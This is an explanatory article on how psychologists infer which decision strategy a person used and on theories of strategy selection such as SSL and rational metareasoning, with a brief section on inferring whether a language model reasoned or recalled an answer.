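# How psychologists infer which strategy a person used, and what this teaches about reading AI reasoning

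## What a strategy is and why it has to be inferred

In the psychology of judgment and problem solving, a strategy is a reusable procedure for turning the information in a problem into an answer. People often have several for the same kind of problem. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a learner who has not yet mastered multiplication but can still get 3 × 5 by adding 5 + 5 + 5. Both methods give 15, so a teacher who sees only the answer cannot tell which one a learner used.

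Since the 1970s, psychologists who study decisions have tried to work out which strategy a person used on a given problem, and why the same person seems to do something else on the next one. They can't observe the strategy directly, so they infer it from the person's answers, response times, records of what the person looked at, and what the person says afterwards. Rieskamp (2008) argues in *The importance of learning when making inferences* that saying someone "selected" a strategy is always an interpretation of how well that strategy fits the person's behaviour, and that a model with no strategies in it might fit better.

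Researchers who study AI language models now face a similar problem. They see an answer, often after pages of written reasoning, and want to know what procedure produced the answer.

### The standard task and three strategies for it

Much of the research on decision strategies uses a simple task in which a person chooses which of two options scores higher on some quantity. Cues are pieces of information about the options that can help with this choice. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) asked which of two German cities has more inhabitants, and the cues were yes/no facts such as whether a city has a team in the top soccer league. The validity of a cue is how often it points to the right option when it favours one of them. Among all pairs of large German cities in which only one has a team, the city with the team is larger in 87%, so the soccer cue has a validity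 of .87. A cue with high validity may rarely be useful. For example, "Is it the national capital?" has a validity of 1.00 but separates the two cities in only 2% of pairs.

Experimenters often replace the cities with invented companies, so that nobody can know the answer beforehand and everyone works from the same cues.

Three strategies for this task come up often. People using take-the-best start with the most valid cue. If one option has a yes on that cue and the other a no, they choose the option with the yes and ignore the remaining cues. If the options are equal, they move to the next most valid cue, and they guess if no cue separates the options. (Gigerenzer and Goldstein's original version has an earlier step for people working from memory, who choose the city they recognise if they recognise only one of the two. This step doesn't apply in experiments with invented companies.) People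 using the weighted additive strategy multiply each cue by its weight, add the products for each option and choose the option with the larger sum. People using tallying count the cues in favour of each option, giving every cue equal weight.

The table shows the three strategies applied to two pairs of options. A 1 means yes, a 0 means no, and the weights are the validities.

| | Validity | First pair: A | First pair: B | Second pair: A | Second pair: B |
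|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue 1 | .90 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cue 2 | .80 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cue 3 | .70 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cue 4 | .65 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Take-the-best | | picks A | | picks A | |
| Weighted sum | | 0.90 | 2.15 (picks B) | 1.70 (picks A) | 0.70 |
| Tally | | 1 | 3 (picks B) | 2 (picks A) | 1 |

On the first pair, take-the-best stops at cue 1 and picks A, while the other two strategies pick B because the three weaker cues together count for more than cue 1. This makes the first pair a diagnostic problem, meaning that the candidate strategies give different answers to it. On the second pair, all three strategies pick A, so someone who answers "A" may have used any of them or guessed.

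Most problems are like the second pair. Four yes/no cues allow 16 different profiles, which give 120 pairs of options whose profiles differ. With the validities in the table, take-the-best and the weighted additive strategy choose different options on just 9 of those pairs. Tallying never favours a different option from the weighted additive strategy. The two differ only on the 27 pairs where the counts tie, because tallying then has to guess while the weighted sums still favour one option. An investigator who drew pairs at random would therefore learn nothing from most of the session. Careful design helps only partly. For *Verbal Reports Reveal Strategies in Multiple-Cue Probabilistic Inference*, Walsh, Collins and Gluck (2015) built a session of 120 choices between stocks, and take-the-best and the weighted additive strategy disagreed on 20 of them. The answers separated weighted adding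 from tallying so weakly that Walsh and colleagues merged the two into one category.

The name "weighted additive strategy" covers more than one procedure. Gigerenzer and Goldstein score two imaginary cities about which a person knows some facts and not others. If only the yeses count, the second city scores higher, 2.3 to 1.7. If each known no also counts against a city, the first scores higher, 1.0 to 0.8, even though the person's knowledge and the validities are the same. So an investigator has to specify the exact version of a strategy before asking whether anyone used it.

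### The adaptive toolbox

The idea that people rely on simple procedures like these goes back to Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality". Economists had modelled a decision maker who knows all the options, foresees their consequences and can compute the best one. Simon's 1955 proposal, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, was to model instead the behaviour that real organisms can manage with the information and computing capacity available to them. He later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task and the abilities of the actor. On this view, it makes little sense to judge a procedure without knowing where someone will use it.

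In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) broke each decision strategy down into elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and measured effort by the number of steps. They then simulated ten strategies in different settings. Some shortcuts were nearly as accurate as full weighing and took much less effort. Under time limits, several were more accurate, presumably because a short procedure is closer to finished when time runs out. No single shortcut did well in every setting, so a person who wanted to be both accurate and quick would need several strategies and a way to choose among them. This balance of effort against accuracy became the theme of their book, *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993).

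The best-known name for this repertoire is the adaptive toolbox, from *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999) by Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. On this view, the mind holds a set of simple strategies and uses different ones in different environments. Each strategy combines a rule for what to look up first, a rule for when to stop looking, and a rule for deciding based on what was found. Recombining these rules can produce new strategies.

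Research on the toolbox defines success differently from the earlier work. Payne and colleagues studied preferences, such as choices between gambles, where no outside fact makes a choice correct. They scored a strategy by how well it agreed with weighted adding, so a shortcut could at best match weighted adding. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, summarise tests against facts, such as which city is larger. Across 20 data sets, take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average and got 71% of new cases right. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method for finding the best weights, used 7.7 cues and got 68% right. Regression was more accurate on the data it had been fitted to, at 77% against 75%.

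These results show how well take-the-best would do if people used it, but they aren't evidence that anyone does. Gigerenzer and Goldstein acknowledged this in 1996, when they provisionally assumed that people use it and tested only its accuracy. Todd and Gigerenzer also concede that they had not yet addressed how people choose a strategy for a particular problem, which is a large gap in a theory whose main claim is that people choose well.

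### Evidence that people have several strategies

To find out what people do, experimenters changed the task and watched whether behaviour changed with it. Payne and colleagues considered it a major finding of research up to 1986 that the same person sometimes weighs good points against bad ones and sometimes skips most of the information. For example, people took more shortcuts when they had more options. In their own two experiments, Payne and colleagues recorded which pieces of information people opened and when. Under time pressure, people's behaviour changed broadly as the simulations had suggested it would.

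Much of the evidence on take-the-best comes from a stock-market game in which participants uncover cues about companies, often at a price, before choosing one. In *Challenging some common beliefs*, Bröder and Newell (2008) review a decade of this evidence from their two laboratories. When cues were expensive, the choices of about 65% of participants fitted take-the-best. These participants may only have wanted to save money on cues, so Bröder and colleagues held the price of a cue constant and varied how much take-the-best earned relative to weighted adding. Across 11 conditions, the share of people whose choices fitted take-the-best rose with its relative payoff (r = .83).

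That correlation is impressive, but the task was new to the participants in each condition, so it compares groups and does not show that any individual switched strategies. More people behaved as if they used take-the-best where it suited the task better, though many in every condition used the less suitable strategy. *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* (Newell and Shanks, 2003) also found take-the-best more common when information was costly and people knew the validities. But it found large differences between individuals and much behaviour that contradicted the strategy, mainly people who kept looking after they had found a deciding cue.

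Other studies classify each person by the strategy that best fits their choices. Walsh and colleagues found that this was take-the-best for 12 of their 19 participants and weighted adding or tallying for 6, with one participant tied. Search records were reasonably consistent with this classification. The take-the-best group stopped right after the first deciding cue on 85% of trials, while the other group did so on 51%. In *Fast and effective*, where 26 people judged job candidates in about a second and a half each time, weighted adding was more common than take-the-best (59% versus 29%). But a method that assigns each person a single strategy cannot show whether that person used two.

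Some tasks reveal more about a person's strategy because the answer is a number instead of a choice between two options. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study by Woike and colleagues of more than 10,000 answers to problems such as estimating how likely a disease is after a positive test. About 64% of the answers matched the result of one of six rules, including Bayes' rule (the correct formula), to within 0.1%. This toolbox of six rules also fitted the answers better than models with a single process. It still leaves more than a third of the answers unexplained, and Fenwick and colleagues object, as in their multiplication example, that a person whose answer agrees with Bayes' rule may have reached it another way.

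### Mixtures and blends

A person can use more than one strategy in two ways. In a mixture, each response comes from one strategy, but not always the same one. In a blend, several strategies contribute to every response.

Rieskamp's model is a mixture, in which the probability of choosing A is the sum, over all strategies, of the probability of using that strategy times the probability that it leads to A. Someone might use take-the-best on 70% of problems and weighted adding on the other 30%, with an application error of 5%, meaning that one answer in twenty differs from the one the strategy prescribes. This person chooses A with probability .70 × .95 + .30 × .05 = .68 on the first pair in the table, and with probability .95 on the second pair, where both strategies prescribe A.

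Another person could blend the two strategies by always adding up the cues but giving the best one a weight of 2.30 instead of .90. On the first pair, the sums are nearly equal, 2.30 for A and 2.15 for B, so with a little randomness this person will also choose A about 68% of the time. On the second pair, A's sum is much higher, and the person almost always chooses it. The two people would be hard to tell apart by their choices on these pairs, even though only the first person changes procedure from problem to problem.

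Behaviour does not always fit the distinction. On six trials, Walsh and colleagues saw participants look up cues in the order that take-the-best prescribes, continue after finding a deciding cue, and then choose the option that most cues favoured. Six trials are very few, but they are what one would expect if people can take the search rule from one strategy and the decision rule from another.

### What it means to say that a language model reasoned

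A language model is a neural network, a very large system of simple calculations, that its developers have trained to predict how a text continues. It produces an answer piece by piece, adding each predicted fragment to the text and running again. The activations are the numbers inside the network while it processes an input. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and the text of those steps is its chain of thought. A chain of thought looks much like a person thinking aloud. It is faithful if it correctly states what produced the answer, but even a tidy series of steps can accompany an answer that was produced in another way.

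People often say that a model "reasoned" on one occasion and "pattern-matched" on another. They are claiming that the model uses a mixture of at least two procedures, working out the answer from the facts of the problem when it "reasons" and reproducing an answer from similar problems in its training text when it "pattern-matches".

In an old puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. A model can work this out by algebra or recall it, since the puzzle and its solution are all over the internet. The correct answer doesn't show which it did, just as an "A" on the second pair in the table doesn't show which strategy a person used. If the total is $1.30 instead, algebra gives 15 cents and recall of the famous answer gives 5. One answer is still too little evidence to call the process "reasoning" or "pattern-matching", because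 a model that is right may have seen the altered puzzle too, and a model that is wrong may have made a slip in a real calculation.

Researchers can record every activation in a language model, while nobody can do anything comparable with a living brain, but they still have to infer the model's strategy from those recordings. The same network, with the same trained weights, does the same sorts of multiplication and addition whether it is using algebra or recalling an answer, so saying which of the two it did is already an interpretation.

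### Three explanations of the variety

Psychologists disagree about why people's behaviour varies. According to strategy-selection learning (SSL), people choose each strategy in proportion to the reward it has brought them. According to rational metareasoning, they predict how well and how quickly each strategy would solve the problem, and choose accordingly. According to evidence-accumulation models, people use a single decision process, which gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, and an apparent change of strategy is a change in that threshold.

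The third explanation, unlike the first two, doesn't need a toolbox. A person with a low threshold stops at the first cue that favours an option and so appears to use take-the-best. With a high threshold, the same person goes through all the cues and appears to add them up. Bröder and Newell, whose own experiments supply much of the evidence for the toolbox, judged in 2008 that the data were not enough to decide between the two accounts, because one can redescribe any apparent switch of strategy as a shift of threshold, or vice versa.

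## First explanation: people learn which strategy pays

An early explanation of how people choose a strategy was that they compare costs and benefits. In Lee Roy Beach and Terence Mitchell's 1978 model, each strategy has a cost and some probability of reaching a correct solution, which brings a benefit. Strategies that are more likely to be right tend to cost more. A person uses the strategy whose expected benefit exceeds its cost by the most. Payne and colleagues' work on effort and accuracy is of the same type. The 2016 review *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection* describes these models as top-down because in them people already know each strategy's costs and benefits and choose, presumably consciously, from that knowledge.

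A stock-market experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks (2003) shows what the calculation might look like. Participants could look up as many as six cues at 1 penny each, and earned 7 pence for a correct answer. Guessing without cues earned 3.5 pence on average. Buying all six cues left a profit of at most 1 penny, so anyone who did this arithmetic would never buy them all. Buying only the best cue, which had a validity of .90, earned an average of .90 × 7 − 1 = 5.3 pence when that cue favoured one of the companies.

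Comparing costs and benefits is easy here because both are in pence. Usually a theory has to put time, effort and accuracy on one scale. Comparing strategies is also a task in itself, so a person needs a strategy for doing it, and choosing that strategy takes another comparison, and so on without end. Rieskamp raises this regress and points out that nobody had specified the cost-benefit account precisely enough to run it as a model. Lieder and Griffiths (2017) object in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* that a complete cost-benefit analysis would usually take much longer than just using the most accurate strategy.

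The regress stops if, at some level, people can choose a strategy without deliberating. In their 1993 book, Payne and colleagues suggested that experience could also teach people which strategy offers a good balance between accuracy and effort. The theory of strategy-selection learning makes experience the main explanation for how people choose strategies.

### The equations of SSL

In place of a comparison made in advance, Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed a running record of reward. Each strategy *i* has an expectancy *q*(*i*), a positive number that grows when the strategy pays. On trial *t*, the probability of using a strategy is its share of the total:

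pₜ(i) = qₜ(i) / Σⱼ qₜ(j)

If two strategies have expectancies of 60 and 40, a person uses the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. People therefore keep trying the strategy that has done worse so far, and can find out if it has become the better one.

The expectancies on the first trial are

q₁(i) = r × w × β(i)

Here *r* is the payoff for a correct answer, and including it makes tasks with different payoffs comparable. The initial preferences β(i) lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The initial association *w* sets how much weight those preferences have relative to later experience. A *w* of 18 gives them the weight of 18 correct answers, and a larger *w* means slower learning. SSL does not explain where the initial preferences come from. They could come from earlier tasks or from a quick judgment of costs and benefits, so the two accounts can both be true on the first trial, but they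 differ on how long that first judgment lasts.

After each choice, the strategy that the person used receives the payoff it brought:

qₜ(i) = qₜ₋₁(i) + Iₜ₋₁(i) × rₜ₋₁(i)

The indicator *I* is 1 if the person used the strategy and 0 otherwise. A loss lowers the expectancy, but never below a small positive minimum (0.0001 in Rieskamp's analyses).

Finally, people make slips, at the rate of the application error ε. If there are more than two options, the wrong ones share ε equally. The probability of choosing option *a* is then

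pₜ(a) = Σᵢ pₜ(i) × pₜ(a | i, ε)

This is the mixture described in the previous section, except that the probability of using each strategy now changes with experience.

Rieskamp later fitted these equations to the choices of Newell, Weston and Shanks's participants. The average estimates were 18 for the initial association, .41 for the initial preference for take-the-best (leaving .59 for the weighted additive strategy) and .18 for the application error. A person with these values starts with a total expectancy of 7 × 18 = 126, made up of 51.7 for take-the-best and 74.3 for the weighted additive strategy. Suppose this person uses take-the-best once and earns 7 pence, ignoring search costs. The expectancy for take-the-best rises to 58.7 and the total to 133, so the probability of using take-the-best rises from .41 to .44.

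Slips make the change in behaviour even smaller. The probability that this person gives take-the-best's answer on a diagnostic problem rises from .44 to .46. A change this small can't be seen in single choices, so Rieskamp estimated the parameters from each person's whole sequence of choices.

If the payoff is what remains after paying for the cues, it already accounts for search costs. A correct answer then earns the strategy 6 if the person bought one cue and 1 if they bought all six. People therefore come to use frugal strategies more often without first working out that they are cheap.

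The equations also imply that learning slows down. If our participant had already collected 100 rewards and still had a preference of .41 for take-the-best, another 7 pence for using it would raise that preference by only half a percentage point. An expectancy is a sum of rewards, not an average, so a strategy can have a high expectancy just because the person uses it a lot. The person should still eventually come to prefer the better strategy, because its expectancy grows by a larger percentage per trial, but this may take a long time.

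### Assigning credit when the strategy is unknown

The update depends on which strategy the person used, which the investigator doesn't know. In his reanalyses, Rieskamp assumed that people used the strategy that prescribes the option they chose. If both strategies prescribe that option, each gets a share of the reward proportional to its current probability. The table shows how a reward of 7 pence changes the expectancies under this rule.

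| Which strategy prescribed the rewarded answer | Take-the-best | Weighted adding | Probability of take-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the first choice) | 51.7 | 74.3 | .41 |
| Only take-the-best | 58.7 | 74.3 | .44 |
| Only weighted adding | 51.7 | 81.3 | .39 |
| Both | 54.5 | 78.5 | .41 |

When both strategies prescribe the answer, both expectancies grow by the same percentage, so the preference doesn't change. But these problems raise the total expectancy, so later rewards have less effect. After 50 correct answers to such problems, a reward for take-the-best on a diagnostic problem would raise its probability only to .42. Newell, Weston and Shanks drew their pairs of companies at random, so both strategies probably prescribed the same answer on most of their problems.

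But the participant presumably used only one strategy on each of these problems, and under the theory that strategy should get all the credit. Splitting the credit between the strategies is correct on average but can be far off for an individual. If someone happened to use take-the-best on the first ten such problems and was right each time, their real preference for it would rise to .62, while Rieskamp's rule would leave the estimate at .41.

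Diagnostic problems have a different weakness. With an application error of .18, some answers that match take-the-best are slips by people who were using weighted adding. For our participant at the start of the session, about 24% of the answers matching take-the-best are such slips, but the rule gives take-the-best full credit for each one. The expectancies in a fitted SSL model are therefore estimates that depend on a guess about which strategy the person used, which is what the model is supposed to help infer.

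### Rieskamp and Otto's experiments

Rieskamp and Otto tested the theory in four studies in which participants made repeated choices and received feedback. In the first, as Lieder and Griffiths describe it, participants made 168 choices between two investments, in seven blocks of 24. Five yes/no cues described each investment, and participants were shown each cue's validity. One group worked in an environment that rewarded take-the-best, the other in one that rewarded weighted adding. In Lieder and Griffiths's simulation, built to match the experiment's reward probabilities, the suitable strategy received positive feedback 92% of the time and the other strategy 58%.

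Participants initially preferred weighted adding. On the diagnostic problems, the group that earned more by using take-the-best chose the take-the-best answer increasingly often, while the other group chose it less often over time. Both groups had the same kind of cues but were rewarded for different choices, so the experiment is good evidence that feedback changed how people chose.

In all four studies, the strategy that performed best in the environment also predicted people's choices best once they had enough practice. SSL predicted choices more accurately than three extended versions of itself and an exemplar model, in which people judge a new case by its similarity to cases they remember instead of using such strategies. According to Rieskamp, the average probability SSL gave to the choices people made was between .74 and .79 in these experiments. Guessing would have given .33 in the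 experiment with three options. The estimated application errors averaged only .05 to .07.

Some of the best support for SSL comes from researchers with a competing theory. Lieder and Griffiths fitted both SSL and their own theory, rational metareasoning, to the data from the first experiment, and SSL's mean squared error was less than half as large (0.0018 against 0.0043). They caution that both models had only two strategies available, and they expect a larger repertoire would have helped their own.

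Rieskamp's caution about the word "selected" applies to these good fits too. He lists several kinds of model that could explain the same choices without a repertoire of strategies, including neural networks, exemplar models and evidence accumulation, and says a proper comparison needs experiments in which the models predict different choices. The theory has outperformed one exemplar model, which is a start, but its own proponents ran that comparison, and it ruled out only one of many competitors.

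### Learning when information is expensive

Rieskamp's first reanalysis used the experiment with the 1-penny cues, in which 24 people made 180 choices each. The cost-benefit account implies they should have preferred a frugal strategy from the start, because they knew the prices and buying every cue could not be profitable.

Newell, Weston and Shanks had classified people using only the last third of the session, because they expected people to explore and learn at the beginning. In that last third, 11 of the 24 participants seemed to use take-the-best, 9 seemed to weigh up more of the evidence, and 4 seemed to choose at random. Rieskamp analysed the diagnostic problems from the whole session. Weighted adding predicted the early choices better, even though it cost more to use, and take-the-best overtook it only later. SSL reproduced this crossover and gave the observed choices an average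 probability of .71. The initial preference for take-the-best averaged .41 but varied widely between people. Fourteen started out preferring weighted adding, and ten preferred take-the-best.

The reanalysis counts against the idea that people work out the best strategy as soon as they see the prices. But the participants also had to learn the validities of the cues, which nobody had told them. They first saw the rank order after 60 choices, and saw it again after 120. Someone who uses take-the-best but has the cues in the wrong order will often choose the same option as weighted adding. For instance, in the first pair of the earlier table, a person who starts with cue 2 picks B, as weighted adding does, while a person who starts with cue 1 picks A. Someone who then learned the right order would seem to switch from weighted adding to take-the-best, even though they had used take-the-best all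 along.

The timing fits this explanation. People's choices shifted most after the second block of 30, when they first saw the rank order. Rieskamp himself attributes the slow start to people still learning the validities, and says the two kinds of learning are difficult to separate. A defender of the cost-benefit account could add that buying many cues makes sense early on for someone who doesn't yet know which ones are good, and that a person who has already paid for six cues has no reason to ignore five of them. Rieskamp and Otto's first experiment is stronger evidence for strategy learning, because its participants could see the validities from the beginning.

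### When the environment changes

The second reanalysis concerns an experiment by Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer (2006), in which people chose among three shares described by four cues. Each piece of information a participant looked up reduced the eventual gain by 4%, so looking up all twelve reduced it by 48%. The experiment had two halves of 80 choices. In each half, either take-the-best or weighted adding earned more, and for half of the participants the better strategy changed at the midpoint.

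Rieskamp classified each participant as using one strategy or the other. The table gives the share of participants whose choices fitted the strategy that suited their environment at the time.

| Environment at the time | First half | Second half, no change | Second half, just after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours take-the-best | 79% | 77% | 65% |
| Favours weighted adding | 58% | 70% | 27% |

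Most people who practised take-the-best kept choosing as if they used it after it stopped being the better strategy. People who started with weighted adding seem to have adapted well by switching to take-the-best, but the 65% is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Each strategy predicted only about 40% to 55% of their choices on diagnostic problems, so they had probably never settled firmly on weighted adding. Bröder and Schiffer, whose own classification allowed more versions of weighted adding, found no such switch.

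Their explanation was that people have two modes. When people face something new, they deliberate and pick a suitable strategy, which then becomes a routine they apply without checking whether it still pays. Rieskamp argues that a single learning process is enough. People did not pick the suitable strategy at the outset, although the two-mode explanation requires it. Where weighted adding paid more and the environment stayed the same, take-the-best still predicted more choices for the first 40 trials. Weighted adding gradually caught up and predicted more choices in the second half. A single label for the whole session can hide such learning, because someone who switches late from take-the-best to weighted adding may still be classified as a take-the-best user.

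SSL predicts slow adaptation after a change for two reasons. Someone who strongly prefers take-the-best rarely tries the alternative, so they rarely find out that it now earns more reward. Take-the-best has also accumulated reward over 80 trials, and the alternative's total has to catch up.

SSL predicted even slower adaptation than Rieskamp observed. When he extended the simulation beyond the end of the experiment, weighted adding became the more likely strategy only after about 100 more trials, or 180 trials after the change. Participants also still favoured take-the-best when the experiment ended, but they were moving away from it faster than SSL predicted.

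The original theory makes people treat a reward from 150 trials ago like one they have just received. Rieskamp therefore added forgetting, so that every expectancy shrinks by a fraction φ before the new reward comes in:

qₜ(i) = (1 − φ) × qₜ₋₁(i) + Iₜ₋₁(i) × rₜ₋₁(i)

The average estimate of φ was .07, so a reward keeps 93% of its influence from one trial to the next and loses about half in ten trials (.93¹⁰ ≈ .48). If every trial gives the same reward, total expectancies level off at about 14 times that reward instead of growing without limit. A previously rewarded strategy can therefore no longer have a lead that takes hundreds of trials to undo.

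Adding forgetting brought the predicted curves much closer to the average behaviour of the groups whose environment had changed, but it did very little to improve predictions for individuals. The average probability that the model gave to people's actual choices was .58 with or without forgetting. Rieskamp also compared the two versions using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model for each extra parameter. The version with forgetting scored better for only 30 of the 120 participants, and the proportion was much the same whether or not a person's environment had changed. Rieskamp concludes that the original, simpler theory is preferable, but that theory still gets the groups' speed of adaptation wrong.

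Both versions also fit this experiment less closely than they fit Rieskamp and Otto's own. The estimated application error was .26, which would mean that people departed from their chosen strategy on about one choice in four. Rieskamp thinks they more likely weighted the cues differently than he assumed. If so, much of the estimated error comes from people correctly applying a version of a strategy that was not on his list.

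### RELACS and SCADS

Ido Erev and Greg Barron published another learning model, RELACS (reinforcement learning among cognitive strategies), in 2005. Each strategy's record in this model is instead a weighted average of its payoffs, with recent payoffs counting most. Each use of a strategy moves its average part of the way towards the latest payoff. If each new payoff has a weight of .1, the average from before a change in the environment has only 35% of its original weight after ten more uses. Forgetting is therefore built into the model, and frequent use alone does not raise a strategy's average. The probability of choosing a strategy rises exponentially with its average, and differences between averages count for less when payoffs vary widely.

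Both models start with a fixed list of strategies. In a related theory, RCCL (represent, construct, choose, learn), people first construct strategies from the task features they notice, then choose among them by their success rates. *Task representation and individual differences affect strategy selection and problem-solving performance* (2025) describes itself as a follow-up to one of only two earlier studies that tested this theory directly.

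SSL and RELACS also keep one record per strategy for the whole environment, however much the problems differ. Jeff Shrager and Robert Siegler's SCADS (1998), a model of how children choose among methods of arithmetic, keeps separate records for different types of problem. Each time a child uses a strategy, the strategy becomes more strongly associated with that type of problem, especially if the answer was right. Each strategy also has an association with problems in general. The model multiplies the two associations for each strategy and selects the strategy with the highest product.

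Lieder and Griffiths found that SCADS fitted Rieskamp and Otto's first experiment almost as well as SSL did. All the problems in a group rewarded the same strategy, so the data could hardly show whether people kept one record or several. SCADS can in principle learn to count on one type of problem and recall the answer on another, but this is difficult because the model multiplies the global association by the type-specific one. If a child's global association with counting is ten times as strong as with recall, recall comes out stronger on a given type only if its association with that type is more than ten times as strong as counting's. When Lieder and Griffiths trained the model on a varied set of choices between gambles, the global associations dominated and it always settled on a single strategy.

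## Second explanation: people predict which strategy suits the problem

Under SSL, a person brings the same preferences to every problem. If take-the-best has worked well, they will probably use it next, even when the next problem has obvious signs that the strategy will fail. In rational metareasoning, which Lieder and Griffiths adapted from artificial intelligence research in 2017, people look at those signs first. They have learned how accurate and how slow each strategy tends to be on similar problems, and they choose the one they expect to bring the most reward after subtracting the value of the time it takes.

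### Reward minus the cost of time

Each strategy *s* has a value of computation (VOC) on each problem:

VOC(s, problem) = E[U | s, problem] − γ × E[T | s, problem]

*U* is the utility of the outcome, *T* is the time the strategy takes, and E is the expected value. γ is the cost of a unit of time, meaning what the person could otherwise earn in it. In the model, people estimate γ from how much they have been earning per second, so their estimate is higher when rewards come quickly.

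Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points. The accuracies and times in this table are invented.

| | Expected accuracy | Expected time | Value if a second costs 0.1 points | Value if a second costs 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 75% | 3 s | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Weighted adding | 90% | 8 s | 8.2 | 5.0 |

Weighted adding earns 1.5 more points on average but takes 5 more seconds, so take-the-best becomes the better choice when each second deducts more than 0.3 points. A different problem can also make take-the-best the better choice. If one cue is much more valid than the rest, take-the-best might be right 88% of the time. Its value would then be 8.5 even when the deduction per second is small, and the person should use it.

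The predictions come from features, which are properties of the problem that a person can notice before solving it, such as the number of options. One weighted sum of the features predicts how long a strategy will take, and another predicts its reward. After using a strategy, the person sees the outcome and the time taken, and adjusts that strategy's weights. For each choice, the model draws one plausible set of weights per strategy and selects the strategy that scores best with those weights. The range of plausible weights is wide for an unfamiliar strategy, so the model sometimes selects it even when another strategy has a higher average estimate. This keeps people from giving up too early on a strategy they have hardly tried.

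### Problems that need different strategies

This theory differs from SSL in using the features of each problem to predict how well a strategy will do. Both theories can take into account the time a strategy takes. Suppose that take-the-best and weighted adding always disagree, and that each is right on half the problems. A general preference for either one, however strong, can't beat chance. Someone who can tell which problems suit which strategy can do much better.

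Lieder and Griffiths gave 100 people 100 such problems, each a choice between two companies applying for a loan. On half the problems, one cue was reliable (a validity of at least .83) and the others were weak (at most .63), so take-the-best was the right strategy. On the other half, the cues were all reliable or all weak, so weighted adding was right. Participants gave the right strategy's answer 76% of the time, and this rate rose from 70% in the first ten trials to 80% in the last ten. *When to use which heuristic* (2015) describes an earlier version with only 30 choices, in which 120 people were right 65% of the time but showed no clear learning.

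SSL can't explain these scores if people have only the two strategies. But Lieder and Griffiths concede that one strategy might work on both kinds of problem, and a different version of weighted adding could do so. Their version uses the validities as weights, so a worthless cue with a validity of .50 still gets more than half the weight of a nearly perfect one. Someone could instead weight each cue by how far its validity exceeds .50. If a .90 cue favours A and cues of .60, .57 and .55 favour B, the sums are .40 and .22, and this person picks A, as take-the-best does. If the three opposing cues have validities of .87, .85 and .83, the sums are .40 and 1.05, and the person picks B, as weighted adding does. The method fails on some problems where every cue is weak, but it would do far better than chance without any switching. It would also explain why 73% of participants were right on the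 first trial.

The sorting experiment is better evidence, because participants said which strategy they would use. Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two ways of putting numbers in order. Cocktail sort involves sweeping back and forth through the list and swapping neighbours, which is quick if the list is short or nearly in order. Merge sort involves combining short sorted lists into longer ones, which is better for long, nearly reversed lists. After 11 practice lists, participants chose a method for each of 18 new lists, knowing they would have to carry out one of their choices.

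Participants chose merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists, but for 30% of the long lists that were nearly in order and 27% of the short ones. Cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so SSL predicts that people would prefer it for every type of list. 83% of participants matched the method to the list, compared with 71% of simulated participants in the metareasoning model. SCADS reached 59%, but only after Lieder and Griffiths gave it categories made for this experiment and a reward that took time into account.

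So people do use a problem's features when they choose a strategy, but it's less clear that they do it in the quick, learned way the theory describes. These participants had just learned two explicit procedures and could look at each list before deciding, which is close to the deliberate weighing of effort against benefits that Beach and Mitchell described.

### When thinking pays

Two other experiments tested whether people adjust to the value of time. In the first, 100 people had four minutes per block to win points from gambles, and could skip any gamble. Looking at the payoffs was rarely worth the time, so the best policy was to pick at random when every outcome was very good and skip everything else. The share of problems on which people looked at any payoff fell from 37% to 19%, and they earned more points per second.

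Bored participants would also look at less, so the next experiment reversed the incentives. Low-stakes gambles were at first a waste of time compared with the high-stakes ones on offer, but later became the only way to win. After that change, the 144 participants in the analysis looked up less on gambles that could only lose, but the share of low-stakes gambles they looked into rose from 49% to 59%, which boredom can't explain. In both experiments, though, people changed less than the model predicted, and a version of the model without features reproduced the first experiment just as well.

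### Gambles and children's addition

The theory also reproduces older findings. In one of Payne and colleagues' experiments, people chose among gambles, sometimes with a 15-second limit and sometimes when one outcome was much more likely than the rest. Both conditions made them focus on the most probable outcome, even though problem types came in random order and nobody received feedback. SSL can't produce this, because its preferences change only after rewards. In Lieder and Griffiths's simulation, the time limit increased the use of quick heuristics by 30% and the unequal probabilities increased it by 44%.

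The simulated participants had already practised on 1,440 problems, and Lieder and Griffiths chose the five features by hand to suit the task. The simulation therefore shows only that people could have acquired this flexibility by learning from features.

Their other example is children's addition. To solve 2 + 4, a child can count out both numbers and then count everything, count on from the first number, count on from the larger number, or recall the answer. Counting everything becomes common early on and then declines, and recall eventually takes over. The model reproduced this sequence over 1,000 simulated problems. Without features, the simulated children went straight from counting everything to recall, perhaps because they couldn't learn that recall works only for familiar sums. SCADS captures the same trends about equally well. Neither success fully explains the sequence. In the metareasoning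 simulation, Lieder and Griffiths added the two counting-on strategies themselves after 90 and 95 problems, about when real children discover them.

### How far this answers the regress problem

Lieder and Griffiths propose that people learn the value of a strategy instead of working it out each time, which avoids an endless series of choices about how to choose. Once people have learned the weights, they only need to compute a few weighted sums, which Lieder and Griffiths think the brain could do in a fraction of a second.

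This stops the regress at the moment of choice, but it moves much of the computation to after each problem, when the model updates its weights by Bayesian regression and works out which features to keep. The formula leaves this computation out. The amount of computation needed to find good strategies is a serious problem for the whole approach. According to *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, this problem led one of the founders of rational metareasoning to abandon the approach.

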